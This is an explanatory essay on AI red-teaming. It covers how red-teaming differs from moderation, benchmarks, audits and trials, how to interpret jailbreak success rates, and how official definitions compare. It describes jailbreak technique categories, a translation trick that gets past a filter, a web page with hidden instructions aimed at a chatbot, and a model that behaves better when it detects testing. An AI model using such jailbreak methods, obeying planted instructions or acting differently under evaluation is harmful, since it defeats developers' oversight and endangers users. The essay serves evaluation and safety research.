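Only 0.1% of the week's conversations were harmful, and only 0.005% were harmful and got past the filter. The red team's success rate of 6% is 1,200 times as high as the second figure because the testers chose their prompts to cause trouble, whereas most customers want help with an email. The success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the chatbot causes harm.

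The 6% also depends on how the testers spent their time, so it isn't a stable measure of the filter's weakness. Suppose they tried the translation trick 15 times and it worked 12 times. If they had used it for all 200 attempts at the same rate, they would have had 160 successes, or 80%. If it had worked on the first try and they had then dropped it, they would have had one success in 186 attempts, or about 0.5%. In all three cases, the company would have learned of the same weakness. It needs the report to describe the phrasing, roughly how reliably it works, and what it produces.

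The example also shows why the company can't rely on moderation to find the weakness. The 50 missed conversations are among 989,060 that the filter did not flag, so a reviewer sampling those at random would have to read nearly 20,000, on average, to find one. The translation trick might not appear in them at all if no customer has thought of it yet. If somebody then posts it on a forum and 500 people try it the following week, an 80% success rate would produce 400 more harmful conversations, and the filter would miss them all. Its catch rate would fall from 95% to 68% even though the filter itself had not changed.

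The red team can't replace the filter's statistics, though, because it has shown that the trick works but not how many people will use it. To estimate that, the company needs a sample of real conversations and people or programs to judge them. Microsoft's Bing Chat team worked with separate measurement teams for much the same reason.

### Filters on chatbots

The filter in this example moderates content, since it checks an existing prompt or answer against a policy and blocks it or lets it pass. It differs from a social network's filter mainly in who is affected. Only the person who asked for the answer sees it, and there is no author who wants it published.

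A chatbot user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or complain, but there is no removed post to restore on appeal. Gillespie and colleagues describe ChatGPT's "thumbs down" button, which opened a menu with options such as "Not factually correct" and "Refused when it shouldn't have". The second option is about as close to an appeal as a chatbot user gets, although they say it isn't evident how the feedback reaches the designers. They don't count the button as red-teaming, because the user need not be acting as an adversary, but users who press it may still be reporting a failure the company never expected.

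Red teams test content filters for two kinds of failure. A tester acting as an adversary tries to get harmful material through, while one acting as an ordinary user may find that the filter blocks something harmless. Grimmelmann mentions an old example of the second failure, the "Scunthorpe problem", in which a crude filter rejects the name of an English town because it contains an obscene word. A chatbot's filter might similarly block a nurse's question about which dose of a medicine is dangerous.

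A flaw in a filter is more serious than one moderator's lapse because, as Grimmelmann observes, software can fail everywhere at once. A tired moderator may miss a post that a colleague would have caught, but a phrasing that gets past the filter may work for anyone who learns it until the developer fixes the flaw. A red team that finds the phrasing first gives the developer time to fix it.

The developer can then add the successful prompts to the filter's training examples, along with harmless prompts that look similar, so that the next version doesn't block every request for a translation. Anthropic used its crowdworkers' attacks in roughly this way to train its scoring model in 2022. The new filter then moderates real conversations, and testers try to break it again. Moderation can also help the red team, since flagged conversations show what people actually ask for.

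This arrangement gives the developer a reason for secrecy. Grimmelmann notes that spam filters work partly because spammers don't know exactly how they work, and a detailed red-team report could give an attacker instructions. According to Pendse and colleagues, many moderators have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and companies encourage or require red-teamers to keep the weaknesses they find inside the organisation. The case for secrecy is stronger for an unfixed weakness than for the policy the filter is meant to enforce. Keeping the policy secret also leaves users guessing why the chatbot refused them.

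### Whose idea of harm

Whether a filter is right or wrong depends on somebody's definition of harm. Gillespie and colleagues worry that AI developers are defining harm much as early social media companies did. The main approach to moderation at those companies was "Feel bad? Take it down", and reviewers relied on gut feeling rather than a public definition of harm. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 had no definition of harm either, and other people often disagreed with their ratings.

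The platforms also began by asking their own engineers and other employees to judge content, and some harms weren't obvious to these people. According to Gillespie and colleagues, such companies often underestimated the harm to women, marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Red teams drawn from a company's staff could miss similar harms. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the departments that deal with abuse on platforms. People from trust and safety know a lot about harmful content, but they may also rely on the platforms' categories and miss what those categories leave out.

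OpenAI described its approach as "starting with an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusting from there. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but testers who start from a company's guesses may miss harms that nobody there has thought of.

The comparison with platforms is more a warning than a finding, because Gillespie and his co-authors, all at Microsoft Research, present their essay as observations and not as an empirical study. They say that outsiders have had little chance to study commercial red teams, so nobody has a clear picture of what those teams overlook. The evidence about platforms is better, partly because the public could see some of the effects of moderation. People noticed when their posts vanished, and journalists could point to the vile ones that remained. When a red team fails to imagine a harm, the failure stays hidden until a customer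 runs into it. If anything, this makes the narrow range of people on a red team more worrying than the same problem among moderators.

Bringing in more people helps, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the debates come from "uncertainty with what we desire to begin with". When Gemini produced pictures of multiracial Nazi-era soldiers, for example, some people thought an image generator should not repeat historical bias, while others thought that correcting for it was "woke" or falsified history. A red team that found these pictures still could not settle how the generator ought to treat every other request for a picture of people.

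Another practitioner helped organise a public red-teaming competition because she thought safety "needs to be defined continuously by a broad range of people". Singh and colleagues support this kind of participation but point out that companies usually invite the public to test a system that already exists. By then the developer has made many of the important choices. Gillespie and colleagues add that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. So wider participation gives a company more information about harm, but the company still decides which objections to act on, much as a platform does when it writes its rules.

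### Is red-teaming moderation in advance?

One practitioner whom Ren and colleagues interviewed compared red-teamers to internet content moderators who test in advance, and the researchers themselves think the boundary between the two jobs has become increasingly blurred. A good argument for this view is that both kinds of worker try to keep the same material away from the same people, often under the same policy. A developer that turns a red-team finding into a filter rule is also deciding in advance how to handle every later answer of that kind.

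The red team showed why the developer needed the rule, but the filter applies it to those answers. If "moderation in advance" means anything specific, it means a filter that checks a post before publication, which still happens after somebody has written the post. Pendse and colleagues accept that reviewing and reporting harmful content is a core part of both jobs, but they say the red-teamer differs by first producing that content. An experienced moderator might be very good at judging a chatbot's answers but unable to provoke bad ones.

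Some failures involve only text that a moderator would allow. A moderator who saw only the meal plan for the user with a history of eating disorders might find nothing wrong with it. The developer has to make the model consider what this user said several messages earlier.

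## How red-teaming differs from benchmarks, audits and other testing

Suppose the developer changes the chatbot to remember a user's history of eating disorders and wants to know whether the change works. The developer could score the chatbot on a fixed list of similar conversations, let volunteers plan meals with it for two weeks, or pay outsiders to report conversations that still go wrong. The developer could also ask its red team to try again.

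*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, counts red-teaming, benchmarks, audits and other tests as evaluation. It warns that AI developers often say "evals" when they mean only benchmarks. The tests differ in what the organisers fix beforehand, who chooses the inputs, and what conclusions the results support.

| Kind of test | What the organisers fix in advance | Who chooses the inputs | What a result can show |
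|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The target and usually the harms of interest | The testers, who change approach as they go | That a particular failure is possible |
| Benchmark | The test items and the scoring rule | Whoever built the test set | How a system scores on those items |
| Capability elicitation | The capability, and tasks that would demonstrate it | Testers, using any technique that helps | That the model can do at least this much |
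| Penetration test | The systems that testers may attack, the rules and the dates | Hired security testers | That an attacker could get in by a particular route |
| Bug bounty | The rules on what counts and what it pays | Any outsider who decides to take part | That a reported flaw is real |
| Audit | The criteria, such as a law or a standard | The auditor, who picks records, people and systems to examine | Whether the evidence meets the criteria |
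| Field test | The setting, the participants and what observers record | People using the system more or less normally | What happens in use of that kind, and how often |
| Randomized trial | The groups, the outcome and the analysis | Participants working on a set task | Whether access to the AI changed what people did |

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. Every model gets the same items, so a developer can compare two models, or one model before and after a repair. But nobody can follow up an interesting answer. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks for generative AI use separate pairs of one question and one response. Such a benchmark would miss the bad meal plan because it leaves out the user's earlier messages.

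Red-teamers can design inputs for the specific system they are testing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key advantage over benchmarks. This freedom also makes an exercise hard to repeat. The report lists several factors that can change the outcome, including the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

Benchmarks also require somebody to have already defined the harm. Microsoft's red team makes this point in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), under the heading "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". When newer models seemed as if they might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, the team had to think through how somebody could use that ability to do harm. People can write sensible test items only after that kind of work.

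### Capability elicitation

Capability elicitation is testing to find the most a model can do, whether or not its safeguards hold. It is the hardest of these practices to separate from red-teaming. In December 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. Its report calls the distinction between elicitation and red-teaming "particularly unclear" and says people often use the two terms interchangeably.

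The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* classifies tests by method and by objective separately. Red-teaming is a method. One objective is to find a model's maximal capability, usually before the developer has added safeguards. For this, testers may train the model further or connect it to extra software. Another objective is to measure how well the safeguards work once they are in place.

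Testing a model's safeguards is different from testing its capabilities. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a safeguard test checks whether a jailbreak can get past the refusal. A capability test checks whether the model's instructions are correct, preferably using a version that never refuses. If a jailbreak produces confident but wrong instructions, the safeguard has failed, but the model may not be very capable. Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity exercise tested both, since the specialists learned to jailbreak the model and then had to judge how useful its answers were.

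CSET suggests that tests of safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison. If the guarded model produces nothing dangerous, its safeguards may be good or it may lack the information, and the comparison would help show which.

Strictly speaking, a successful maximal capability evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because a more skilled tester might later get the model to do more. The Forum, however, says that these evaluations help to establish an upper bound.

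### Penetration tests, bug bounties and audits

Penetration testing is closely related to red-teaming in computer security, and people often use the terms loosely. In a penetration test, the client typically chooses the systems and dates, and the testers look for as many exploitable flaws as they can find. A security red team is more likely to pursue a single goal by any permitted route, often without warning the defenders, so the client also learns whether they notice the attack.

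A penetration test of a chatbot might check whether an outsider can reach the customer database behind it. It usually doesn't check whether the chatbot will write hate speech. Penetration testing and testing of the model's outputs overlap when the model is connected to other services. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service, where testing the model alone would miss failures caused by the connection.

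In a bug bounty, outsiders choose which inputs to test. This brings in people the company would never have thought of hiring, but nobody has to cover the dull parts of the product. A month without reports is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that there were few flaws to find or that the pay was too low for anyone to look.

An audit checks whether set criteria have been met, rather than searching for failures. An auditor might ask whether a developer ran the red-team exercise it had promised, whether the testers knew the subject, and whether anyone fixed the problems they found. If the criteria only concern procedure, a company can pass with an unsafe model, or fail with a harmless one because the company's records are missing. An auditor also needs access to those records. Participants in CSET's workshop wanted companies to be more open, partly so that outsiders could assess how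 a red-team exercise was done.

### Field tests and randomized trials

A field test shows what happens when people use a system more or less as they normally would. In the version Schwartz and colleagues describe, hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system over several sessions, in semi-controlled conditions, and report on what they did next. Annotators then check the conversations for particular problems. Participants aren't trying to make the system fail, so the results are closer to ordinary use than a red team's are. The results also show how people adapt, since someone might check the chatbot's meal plans carefully in the first session but have stopped by the fifth.

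A randomized trial goes further and measures whether the AI made a difference. The organisers randomly assign people to work with or without it, then compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology study in which one group has an AI model and the other has only web search, and both attempt steps in making a pathogen. A red team can show that the model gives accurate instructions, but it takes a trial to find out whether people with those instructions get further than people with a search engine.

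The 2026 guidelines distinguish red-teaming from controlled trials. They define red-teaming as a structured adversarial exercise whose findings concern worst-case behaviour, and say that it does not estimate how access to an AI affects people's performance in general. The trials have weaknesses too. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, or the company may update the model partway through. An average effect near zero can also hide a large effect on some participants, which matters if the fear is that a few skilled people will misuse the model. According to the paper, the guidelines have not yet been tested as a package.

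### What a run without failures can prove

According to CSET, the main limit of red-teaming is that it can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. A single transcript in which a chatbot gives correct instructions for a nerve agent refutes the claim that its safeguards always hold. But the transcript doesn't show how often they fail, because the testers were looking for a failure and may have made a thousand other attempts first.

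Reading a random sample of ordinary conversations helps estimate how often failures occur, but it will usually miss the rare ones. In the invented example of the chatbot with a filter, a reviewer who read 300 randomly chosen conversations from the week would have about a 1.5% chance of seeing any harmful conversation that the filter missed.

If she reads 300 and finds nothing wrong, she can still draw a conclusion. Call the true failure rate p. Each conversation is clean with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is

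(1 − p)^n

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a perfect run becomes. The reviewer can look for the rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time, and rule out anything higher. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That confidence level means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this chatbot has a 95% chance of being safe.

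After 300 clean trials, the bound is 0.99%, so the chatbot could still fail in nearly 1 in 100 conversations. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 clean trials, and at that rate a service with a million conversations a week could still have ten weekly failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that medical statisticians have had a shortcut for calculating this bound, known as the rule of three, since 1983.

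The bound holds only if the trials are independent, come from the kind of use the company cares about, and have a judge who recognises every failure. Red-teamers break the first two conditions on purpose, since they learn from each attempt and choose whatever seems most likely to work. Three hundred failed attacks therefore don't show that customers will meet a failure less than 1% of the time. They may well be more reassuring than 300 ordinary conversations, because the red-teamers were trying hard to cause failures, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much more.

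### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Many red-team reports give an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies usually report the share of goals met, although the name suggests the share of attempts that worked. A goal might be to get instructions for a phishing website, and some studies count it as met if any one of many attempts succeeds.

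If a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so at least one succeeds about 64% of the time. Two teams testing the same prompt on the same model could therefore correctly report 2% and 64%, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures whether any of 50 attempts succeeds.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison. The researchers who ran it attacked a version of Llama 2, Meta's freely downloadable language model, and reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. They judged the rival on one response per prompt. For their own method, they generated 392 responses per prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. Even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance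 of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova's group likens this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

The group then ran its own experiments on two sizes of Llama 2. Under nearly all of the 49 settings, about 20% of single responses succeeded. When the researchers instead counted a prompt as successful if any of 49 responses succeeded, the success rate was higher under settings that made the model's wording more random. In another test, they gave the smaller model 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each. With the randomness turned up, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least succeed more often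 than repeating a plain request.

Some of the requests in that earlier study were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's group thought that only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A high success rate on such a list may mean only that the model answers reasonable questions.

The judge can distort a comparison even when everything else is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful answers half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. Out of 100 answers from the first model, the judge flags 38 of the 50 harmful ones and 8 of the 50 harmless ones, for a score of 46%. For the second model, it flags 45 harmful answers and 15 harmless ones, for a score of 60%. The second model therefore looks much less safe, although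 both produce harmful answers at the same rate.

In practice, judges can disagree about which model is worse. In one study the group cites, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%.

It can also be unclear what a published figure measures. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. For four prompts, the judge rated at least one of the five responses more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the share of bad responses because the card doesn't give their number.

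Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to define what they are measuring before they start, check that the prompts are really harmful, and report the judge's errors for each model separately. They don't apply these demands to all red-teaming, because a team that only wants examples of bad behaviour doesn't need to measure how often it occurs. CSET suggests a different measure, based on how much testers have to change a prompt to get it past the safeguards of each version of a model.

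### How much a clean result should change your mind

Kaur accepts these criticisms but thinks some people have wrongly concluded from them that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. In a July 2026 preprint from a company research lab, Kaur tries to work out which claims a test can support. The central idea is the "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which a single result can change someone's belief, given a limited testing budget.

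The calculation compares two possible failure rates, a higher one and a lower one. It divides the probability of a clean run at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate:

[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds on the higher rate by this number gives the new odds. Someone who thinks the two rates equally likely might test a model on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and find no failures. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result multiplies the odds by 0.073, and belief in the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77 and belief falls only to about 44%. A test of this size is therefore good evidence about common failures but almost useless for rare ones.

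Kaur derives a limit from this: with at most 100,000 trials, no clean run can halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The algebra is correct, and Kaur doesn't claim it is new. But the limit is better treated as a worked example than as a universal value, because it depends on several choices, including the budget and the decision to compare each rate with half that rate.

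Kaur also says that for fairly common failures, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 1% with 520 prompts. This claim needs care because both results in that example favour a lower failure rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should fail two or three times, so seeing only one failure is also evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. With 520 prompts, a clean run outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. In every case, a single failure still proves that the model can fail.

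Kaur also audits eight widely used test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. A suite needs at least 299 prompts to give a model that fails 1% of the time no more than a 5% chance of a perfect score, and seven of the eight have that many. For a model that fails 0.1% of the time, a suite would need about 3,000 prompts, which none of the eight has. Such a model would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench. Comparing two models is harder still, because a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

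"Audit" overstates what Kaur does, which is to count the prompts in each of eight suites and apply the same assumed failure rates to all of them. One suite tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges these limits, and the broad conclusion still holds, because no plausible adjustment would make 2,100 prompts enough to rule out a failure that happens once in 100,000.

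If anything, the calculation overestimates how much the benchmarks can show, because many prompts are variations on the same template, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. Under one plausible assumption about this overlap, 520 prompts in groups of ten provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other over three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

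The same reasoning can cover a human red team, but an expert who tries 100 prompts and learns from each has run one campaign, which counts as a single trial. A campaign is informative to the extent that it would succeed against a dangerous model and fail against an acceptable one. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous drop by a factor of nine. If it would instead succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, even five failed campaigns would cut the odds by a factor of less than eight.

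These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones would be difficult to measure. A developer could try the campaign on a model already known to be dangerous, but would also need a model known to be acceptable, and whether a model is acceptable is what the testing is supposed to establish. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would also make the result look more reassuring than it should. Still, a red team's report that it found no problems would be much easier to believe if the team had first shown that it could detect them.

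### When one kind of test turns into another

A red-team attack can become a benchmark item. If a developer saves its testers' best prompts, fixes a scoring rule and runs the set against every new model, it has built a benchmark, whatever it calls the exercise. OpenAI's regression tests with old jailbreaks come close to this. Automation makes red-teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe, because one model may write thousands of prompts and another may judge the answers, with no human tester involved.

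One way to tell red-teaming from a benchmark is whether the attack changes in response to the target. If DeepMind had reused its half a million machine-written questions on the next chatbot, they would have been a benchmark. The attacker it trained on the chatbot's replies, however, was still searching for questions that would make the chatbot fail.

Using a fixed set of prompts makes results easier to compare, but the set becomes less useful over time. Developers can train their models on it, deliberately or by accident. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a case in which developers train a new version of their system on a benchmark, and the people who run the benchmark don't know. The old and new scores then measure different things, even though the test hasn't changed.

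Red-teaming findings can also lead to new measurements. The Frontier Model Forum recommends red-teaming to identify risks that others can then measure systematically, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. Schwartz and colleagues propose following it with field testing to see to what extent the failures occur in regular use. CSET also suggests releasing a model to a small group of users first, so that red-teamers can learn how people behave with it.

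The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining three kinds of test in one evaluation. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. According to NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, model testing checks whether an application has the abilities and guardrails its maker claims, red-teamers try to make it break the rules, and field testing examines its effects in regular use. One of the pilot's three scenarios was a meal planner. Model testing could confirm that such a planner respects a stated medical condition, while red-teamers could try to get a dangerous diet out of it. Field testing would then show whether people who just want help with dinner ever receive a dangerous diet.

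## Published definitions compared clause by clause

The glossary in NIST's pilot report, included to distinguish the pilot's three tests, defines red-teaming as checking whether an application keeps to its guardrails under "adversarial prompting or stress testing by human testers" (NIST, 2025). DeepMind's 2022 experiment, in which one language model wrote half a million questions for another, would not meet this definition because no human tester wrote the prompts, but it would almost certainly meet a different definition on NIST's website.

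Much of the disagreement between definitions is over qualifiers. One document requires a feature of red-teaming that another describes as only "often" present. This difference can matter to a developer that must give a government its red-team results, or to a customer who has paid for a red team.

### People with permission

NIST's online security glossary takes its definition of "red team" from a 2022 document by the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the US government's most sensitive computers. It defines a red team as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's security. The team aims to improve that security by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders "in an operational environment".

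This entry defines the people rather than the activity, and nearly every part of it is a requirement. They must be a group, which excludes a lone intruder, and they must be authorised, which excludes a criminal gang. Permission has to come from the organisation under attack, although the defenders on duty may not know about it.

The setting also has to be realistic, because a laboratory test can't show whether the client's staff would notice an intruder on an ordinary working day. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* uses almost the same wording and adds an entry for the blue team, which typically has to defend "over a significant period of time" in representative working conditions. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* has a separate entry for a red-team exercise, which must reflect "real-world conditions".

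A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) instead defines red-teaming as an activity. It covers any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour, provided that someone measures the results and uses them to inform or improve defences. Most definitions don't require anyone to use the results. On a strict reading, the Albany definition would exclude the Federal Aviation Administration's red team of the 1990s, which seems unfair because the testers did their job and their managers did almost nothing with the reports.

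### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 relaxed almost all of these requirements. Published in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. The testing often takes place in a controlled environment, and the system's developers often help with it. Under this definition, dedicated red teams "most often" do the testing, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

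Without its qualified parts, the order's definition describes a structured test that looks for flaws in an AI system. The test doesn't strictly need an adversary, a team, a controlled setting or the developer's help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out at the time that the definition goes beyond security and doesn't necessarily require adversarial attacks. The order doesn't define "structured", the only word that separates red-teaming from casual testing.

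The controlled environment is nearly the reverse of the security glossary's operational one. The change has a practical reason. A tester can find out in a closed laboratory whether a model will explain how to make a weapon. She doesn't need unsuspecting defenders, and the developer may prefer that nobody else sees the answer.

In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the order. The term mattered most in a reporting requirement for companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to make these companies report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST guidance, and what they had done to meet safety objectives. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the requirement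 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

Until NIST wrote that guidance, the order listed four interim subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Discriminatory outputs appear in the definition but not on this list. The interim wording covers only testing "that the company has conducted", so on its face a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

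The order gives any measure that would "improve performance on these red-team tests" as an example of safety work. This wording suggests that a red team repeats the same tests, so a better score would need the same caution as results from OpenAI's regression tests.

### What NIST kept and what it changed

NIST had 270 days to produce its guidance, until 26 July 2024. On that day it released *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a set of recommendations for developers. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in NIST's online glossary takes its wording from that document.

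The entry consists only of the order's first sentence. It omits the references to adversarial methods and dedicated red teams, along with the examples of what those teams might look for. A benchmark would fit the remaining definition. A developer that ran AdvBench's 520 harmful requests through its model once, with a computer marking the answers, would have made a structured effort to find flaws. It could claim to have red-teamed the model without anyone having tried to think like an attacker.

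NIST also published a Generative AI Profile that July. It is a guide to managing the risks of generative models and cites the executive order. The profile describes red-teaming as an evolving practice that can take place before or after release. Testers can include members of the public, specialists, and teams that combine people with generative models.

The 2025 pilot report's definition is narrower because it specifies human testers and guardrails. The report defines a guardrail as a written requirement for what an application may tell a user and what it must withhold. An application can break it by revealing too much or too little. In one scenario, the testers tried to get a chatbot to give away the ending of a television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They could also succeed by getting it to withhold harmless facts, such as which other programmes the actors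 had appeared in. A travel assistant failed if it confidently gave false information, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

Written guardrails give testers a clear target, which Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 didn't have, but some answers are still hard to judge. Across 964 uncalibrated risk annotations, the pilot's annotators recorded a guardrail violation 185 times and no violation 445 times. They couldn't tell in 111 cases, and in the remaining 223 they made no determination because of their answer to an earlier question.

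A definition tied to guardrails may also miss harms that no rule covers. NIST seems to have anticipated this, because its questionnaire for red-teamers includes a question about harmful results outside the scenario. A tester who got a meal planner to encourage self-harm could report it there, even if the application had broken no rule about food.

The pilot report limits its glossary to that document, so these differences don't quite amount to NIST contradicting itself. But a company that promises to red-team "as NIST defines it" commits to very little unless it says which NIST document it means.

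### Two definitions from industry

The Frontier Model Forum defines red-teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The word "capabilities" is an important addition because it extends the definition to tests of what a model knows, even when no safeguard has failed. The definition therefore includes much of what CSET would rather call capability elicitation. It also still covers older security work under "infrastructural threats", which include flaws in the data and applications around a model.

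The Forum includes an adversary only in its account of cybersecurity, where red-teaming "emulates realistic attacks". Its definition for AI uses the word "probing", which could describe an attack or an ordinary question. The definition also omits repair, though the Forum goes on to describe red-teaming as iterative, with developers using the results to choose safeguards and then testing again.

Its examples are as broad as its wording. They include DeepMind's automated questions and Anthropic's biosecurity project, in which specialists used a separate, secure interface without the monitoring on Anthropic's public products. The project had the kind of controlled setting the executive order describes, but Anthropic still called red-teaming "presently more art than science".

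NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes the red-teaming of large language models (LLMs) in two ways that don't entirely agree. One comes from *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study for which Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who attack language models, including security professionals, hobbyists and artists. The researchers used grounded theory, building their description from the interviews instead of testing one they already had.

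The study found that red-teamers look for the limits of a system, mean no harm, and work mostly by hand. They also treat red-teaming as a team effort, in the loose sense that they borrow one another's prompts and respect one another's work. The last trait is an "alchemist mindset": they tend to give up on explaining the model and just try things. For example, a red-teamer who senses that a refusal is coming might back off and start a new chat with a slightly different request.

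The study groups their methods into five kinds. The first changes how a request is written, for example by putting it into code. The second uses argument or manipulation, the third shifts the context of the conversation, and the fourth moves the conversation into a fictional world. The fifth, which the study calls stratagems, concerns the person's overall approach to dealing with the model.

NVIDIA's formal definition describes "systematically testing" models, and the systems containing them, for vulnerabilities and behaviours that threaten the systems running or using those models. It does not require a person to do the testing by hand. NVIDIA also offers garak, a free program that tests models for more than 120 categories of vulnerability, and the "r" in its name stands for red-teaming. The company explains that automated tests complement the human activity and can reuse attacks that people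 have already found. That is sensible, but it means that "manual" describes the work of the people in the interviews better than it describes everything NVIDIA calls red-teaming.

The formal definition also fits poorly when a chatbot abuses a customer, which harms a person but doesn't obviously threaten the system the model runs on. NVIDIA deals with this by dividing red-teaming into two kinds. Security red-teaming looks for attacks on confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as a way to extract private training data. Content-based red-teaming looks for bad outputs "under adversarial manipulation", including bigotry, illegal instructions and promises the model's owner never authorised.

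The same attack can fall under either kind of red-teaming, depending on its result. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions for any chatbot that reads it. A security team needs to know if the chatbot then sends someone a customer's address, while insults to the customer are a problem for the people who handle content, whom NVIDIA expects to need help from lawyers or ethicists. NVIDIA advises people to specify which kind of red-teaming they mean, because different audiences make different assumptions.

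On content, the definition requires the model to break a "pre-specified behavior contract", which may be explicit, as in a published model card, or implicit. It is odd to call an implicit contract "pre-specified", and the phrase makes more sense as an acknowledgment that some failures are obvious to everyone although nobody wrote them down. It avoids the gap in NIST's guardrails but leaves more to the tester's judgment.

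NVIDIA dates the whole activity to 2023, which is a little late, since Anthropic and DeepMind had both published red-teaming studies the year before.

### "Adversarial testing" in European law

The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "adversarial testing". Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting this testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Models in this group have capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order.

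Red-teaming appears in an annex on technical documentation as an example of adversarial testing, but the Act's list of definitions includes neither term. "Adversarial" could mean that the tester imitates an attacker, as in the security glossary. In machine learning, it often means only that someone designed the input to make a model fail, whether or not they were imitating an attacker.

In other respects the Act is stricter than the American order. The developer must make sure that the testing happens and keep a record of it. It must also use the testing to reduce the risks found, so a developer that only collected transcripts of harmful outputs would have trouble showing that it had complied.

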